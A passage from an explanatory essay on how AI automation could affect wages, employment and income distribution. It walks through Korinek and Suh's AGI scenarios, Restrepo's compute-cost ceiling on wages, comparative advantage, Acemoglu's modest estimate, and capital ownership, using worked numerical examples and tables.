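The calculation for representatives holds their customers' incomes and the supply of other jobs fixed, and it leaves out wages. If every office cut staff at once, pay would fall, and eventually a person would again be cheaper than a machine. People might then keep their jobs but earn very little. Forecasting that outcome requires a model that determines wages, employment and the number of machines together.

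### A race between automation and investment

Korinek and Suh (2024) built a model of this kind in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can perform every task people can, a stronger condition than doing most cognitive work. They divide work into very small tasks and assume that the economy needs all of them, so a shortage in one holds back the rest. People can do any task. Capital, meaning computers, robots and other equipment, can do tasks up to a level of difficulty that rises every year. One unit of capital does as much of an automated task as one worker.

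Suppose an economy has 100 tasks, 100 workers and machines equal to 1,000 workers. If machines can do 80 of the tasks, each of those gets the equivalent of 12.5 workers, while the other 20 get five people each. The tasks only people can do are the bottleneck, so an extra worker is worth much more than an extra machine, and pay is high. If machines can do 95 tasks, each gets the equivalent of about 10.5 workers, but the remaining five would have 20 people each, which is more than they need. Some people therefore move to automated tasks, where they compete with machines and earn what a machine earns. People start to move once machines can do more than about 91 percent of tasks (1,000 ÷ 1,100).

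The next table applies Korinek and Suh's equations to this economy, using their intermediate assumption about how badly a shortage in one task holds back the others (an elasticity of substitution of 0.5). Output per person and pay both start at 1.

| Tasks machines can do | Output per person | Pay | Labor's share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.3 | 91% |
| 70% | 7.2 | 4.7 | 65% |
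| 80% | 9.6 | 3.7 | 38% |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.2 | 11% |
| 91% or more | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9% |

Everyone has a job in every row. Pay rises until machines can do about 70 percent of tasks, because people concentrate on work that has become more valuable. Pay then falls as too many people crowd into too few tasks. An employment count would not reveal this drop of nearly four-fifths.

Investment in machines can reverse the fall in pay as long as some tasks still need people. If machines can do 90 percent of tasks and the number of machines grows tenfold, pay rises from 1.2 to about 30 because labor is scarce again. If machines can do every task, pay stays at 1 no matter how many machines there are. Pay depends on whether investment keeps ahead of automation and whether automation is ever complete.

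Korinek and Suh simulate four versions of this race.

| Scenario | What they assume | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | The share of tasks only people can do shrinks by 1% a year | Grow about 2% a year, roughly in line with output |
| Baseline AGI | Machines can do everything within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| Aggressive AGI | Machines can do everything within five years | Collapse after about three years |
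| Bout of automation | AI quickly automates many tasks, but a long tail remains | Collapse, then start growing again around year nine |

In the baseline scenario, output grows by 18 percent a year after the collapse, while wages settle at about 36 percent of their initial level. Machines can do 61 percent of tasks at the start and 82 percent at the point of collapse. AI would therefore have to take over a little more than half of the tasks people still do, before investment could respond, to push wages down to what a machine earns. AI that can do most cognitive work would come uncomfortably close to that.

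Faster automation raises long-run wage growth only up to a point. Wages grow by 2 percent a year if the share of tasks left to people shrinks by 1 percent a year, and by 18 percent if it shrinks by 9 percent. Beyond that, faster automation slows wage growth, to 6 percent a year if the share shrinks by 15 percent. If the share shrinks by more than 18 percent a year, wages collapse.

Those limits depend on very high saving. With Korinek and Suh's numbers, households end up investing 56 percent of output, far more than Americans do. If they invested a quarter of output, the stock of machines would grow by only about 2.5 percent a year, and wages would eventually collapse if the share of tasks done by humans shrank faster than that. A period of automation like the one in the fourth scenario would also last much longer.

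Two of their extensions change the wage forecast in opposite directions. If production needs an input in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, and that input accounts for 10 percent of output, wages peak after about ten years and labor stops being scarce after 25, even with business as usual. But if AI also speeds up research, better technology raises the return on all inputs, including labor. Wages could then grow again after a collapse, though from a low level and with most of the gains going to capital.

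### Wages tied to the cost of computing

Pascual Restrepo's *We Won't Be Missed* (2025) examines where an economy ends up once computing can reproduce all valuable human work. He distinguishes bottleneck work, which the economy needs to keep growing, from supplementary work, which it can grow without. As computing expands, firms automate all the bottleneck work and may leave some supplementary work to people. Output then grows with the amount of computing. Wages approach the value of the computing needed to do the same work, and labor's share of income approaches zero. If everyone stopped working, growth would hardly change.

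Suppose $6 of computing could reproduce an hour of a claims clerk's work. No insurer would then pay a clerk more than $6 an hour, however good she was. If reproducing an hour of a nurse's work took $60 of computing and robotics, a nurse could earn up to $60 an hour. Pay would then reflect how hard a job is for machines, which often differs from how hard it is for people. Korinek and Suh point out that a computer can add two numbers in a single operation but needs a great many to see and move around a room.

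Restrepo's result is about the long run and assumes that AI will eventually be able to do every essential task. Korinek and Suh's business-as-usual scenario assumes that AI will never be able to do some of these tasks. Evidence about today's chatbots cannot settle which assumption is right, because in both models people could keep a lot of work for years.

### Comparative advantage

The usual reason for expecting people to stay employed is comparative advantage, the principle that someone who is worse at everything can still gain by doing the work in which she is least far behind. A common example is a lawyer who types faster than her secretary but hires him anyway, because an hour of typing costs her an hour of legal fees. The economics writer Noah Smith applied the principle to AI in *Plentiful, High-Paying Jobs in the Age of AI* (2024), arguing that as long as computing is limited, using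 it for one job means giving up another.

Suppose a processor can settle 100 claims an hour or do research worth $1,000 an hour. A clerk settles two and a half claims an hour and can't do the research. Each claim the processor settles displaces $10 of research, so the insurer would pay a clerk up to $25 an hour to settle claims, even though the processor is 40 times faster.

The argument correctly implies that the clerk will have work, but her wage depends on what else the processor could do. As firms build more processors, they run out of research worth $1,000 an hour. If the next-best use is worth $100 an hour, settling a claim by machine costs $1 and the clerk can earn at most $2.50 an hour. If it is worth $10 an hour, she can earn at most 25 cents an hour, though she has a comparative advantage in claims in all three cases.

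So comparative advantage protects wages only while computing is scarce relative to its valuable uses. It may well be scarce for some years, since chips, power stations and data centers take time to build. That scarcity is hard to rely on for longer, because high returns on computing lead firms to build more.

A low ceiling on pay can also eliminate jobs. An employer can't legally offer $2.50 an hour where the minimum wage is higher, and many people would refuse it. The clerk might not be able to live on it, particularly if data centers bid up the price of the land and energy that people need. Horses kept a comparative advantage in some work after the tractor arrived, but that work was often worth less than their feed.

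### Economists who expect modest effects

Daron Acemoglu's estimate in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) was far smaller. He estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity, the output from given amounts of labor and capital, by no more than 0.66 percent over ten years. He multiplied the share of tasks, by value, for which he expected firms to use AI profitably in that time (about 4.6 percent) by the expected cost savings on those tasks (about 14 percent).

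Acemoglu's calculation is sound and doesn't conflict with Korinek and Suh's. They differ over the inputs, which Acemoglu took from studies of early chatbots and image recognition. If AI could profitably do 40 percent of tasks and cut their cost by 40 percent, the same multiplication would give 16 percent. AI has kept improving since 2023, and his estimate shows how little it would have changed the economy if it had stopped improving then.

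Esposito and Zhang find small effects on working hours for a different reason. In their model, total hours fall only because existing products take time to expand. In the long run, hours depend largely on what people do with higher incomes. They assume that a 1 percent rise in consumption leads people to offer about 0.3 percent fewer hours at the same wage. Some of the fall in hours would then be leisure that people chose rather than layoffs, though the two can look alike in statistics on hours worked.

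In their model, people stay employed because every product needs some hired labor to maintain it and people still review what AI produces. These assumptions are reasonable for the AI agents of 2026 but in dispute for general AI, because maintaining software and reviewing AI output are cognitive work.

### Physical work and work people want from people

Physical work could be the bottleneck that keeps wages up. If AI did every office task but robots lagged behind, people would still have to install pipes, build houses and lift patients. Such an economy could be near the 70 percent row of the earlier table, where pay is highest.

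But that row treats workers as interchangeable. A claims clerk can't become an electrician in a month, and if millions of clerks took physical jobs that need little training, pay in those jobs would fall first. In an extension where workers differ in skill and in how easily machines can replace them, Korinek and Suh find that a shrinking group earns ever higher wages while most workers' pay drops steeply. Physical work also protects wages only until robots improve, and AI that does research could speed up that improvement.

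People may want some work from other people even when a machine could do it. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and give priests and judges as examples. In their model, reserving enough of these jobs for people can keep labor scarce after full automation becomes possible. People need to keep more than 9 percent of all tasks when machines equal ten times the workforce, but 1 percent is enough when machines equal a hundred times the workforce. So a modest preference for human work could support wages in a very rich economy, if investment produced that many machines.

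The weakness is that Korinek and Suh treat these jobs as tasks the economy can't do without. The law requires a judge at a trial, but customers don't have to insist on a human representative, and those who prefer one at the same price may not pay $10 more per call. Preference alone will therefore probably protect few office jobs.

Governments could also slow automation. Korinek and Suh calculate that doing so in an AGI scenario would significantly benefit workers but reduce output by a growing fraction.

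### Who owns the machines

A collapse in wages can leave people rich or poor, depending on how much capital they own. In Korinek and Suh's main model, one representative household does all the work and owns all the capital, so its total income still rises when wages fall. Real households own very unequal amounts of capital.

Suppose 10 of the 100 people in the earlier economy own all the machines. When machines can do 70 percent of tasks, the other 90 people earn 4.7 each and the owners receive about 30 each. When machines can do everything, average income rises from 7.2 to 11, but the 90 receive 1 each and the owners receive 101 each. With equal ownership, everyone would receive 11.

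A tax on the machines' income could close much of the gap. Bringing the 90 back up to 4.7 would take about a third of that income. The tax's effect on wages depends on when it starts. While some tasks still need people, a tax that discouraged investment would also hold down wages, because investment keeps labor scarce. Once machines can do everything, more machines no longer raise wages, so the tax would slow growth without reducing anyone's pay.
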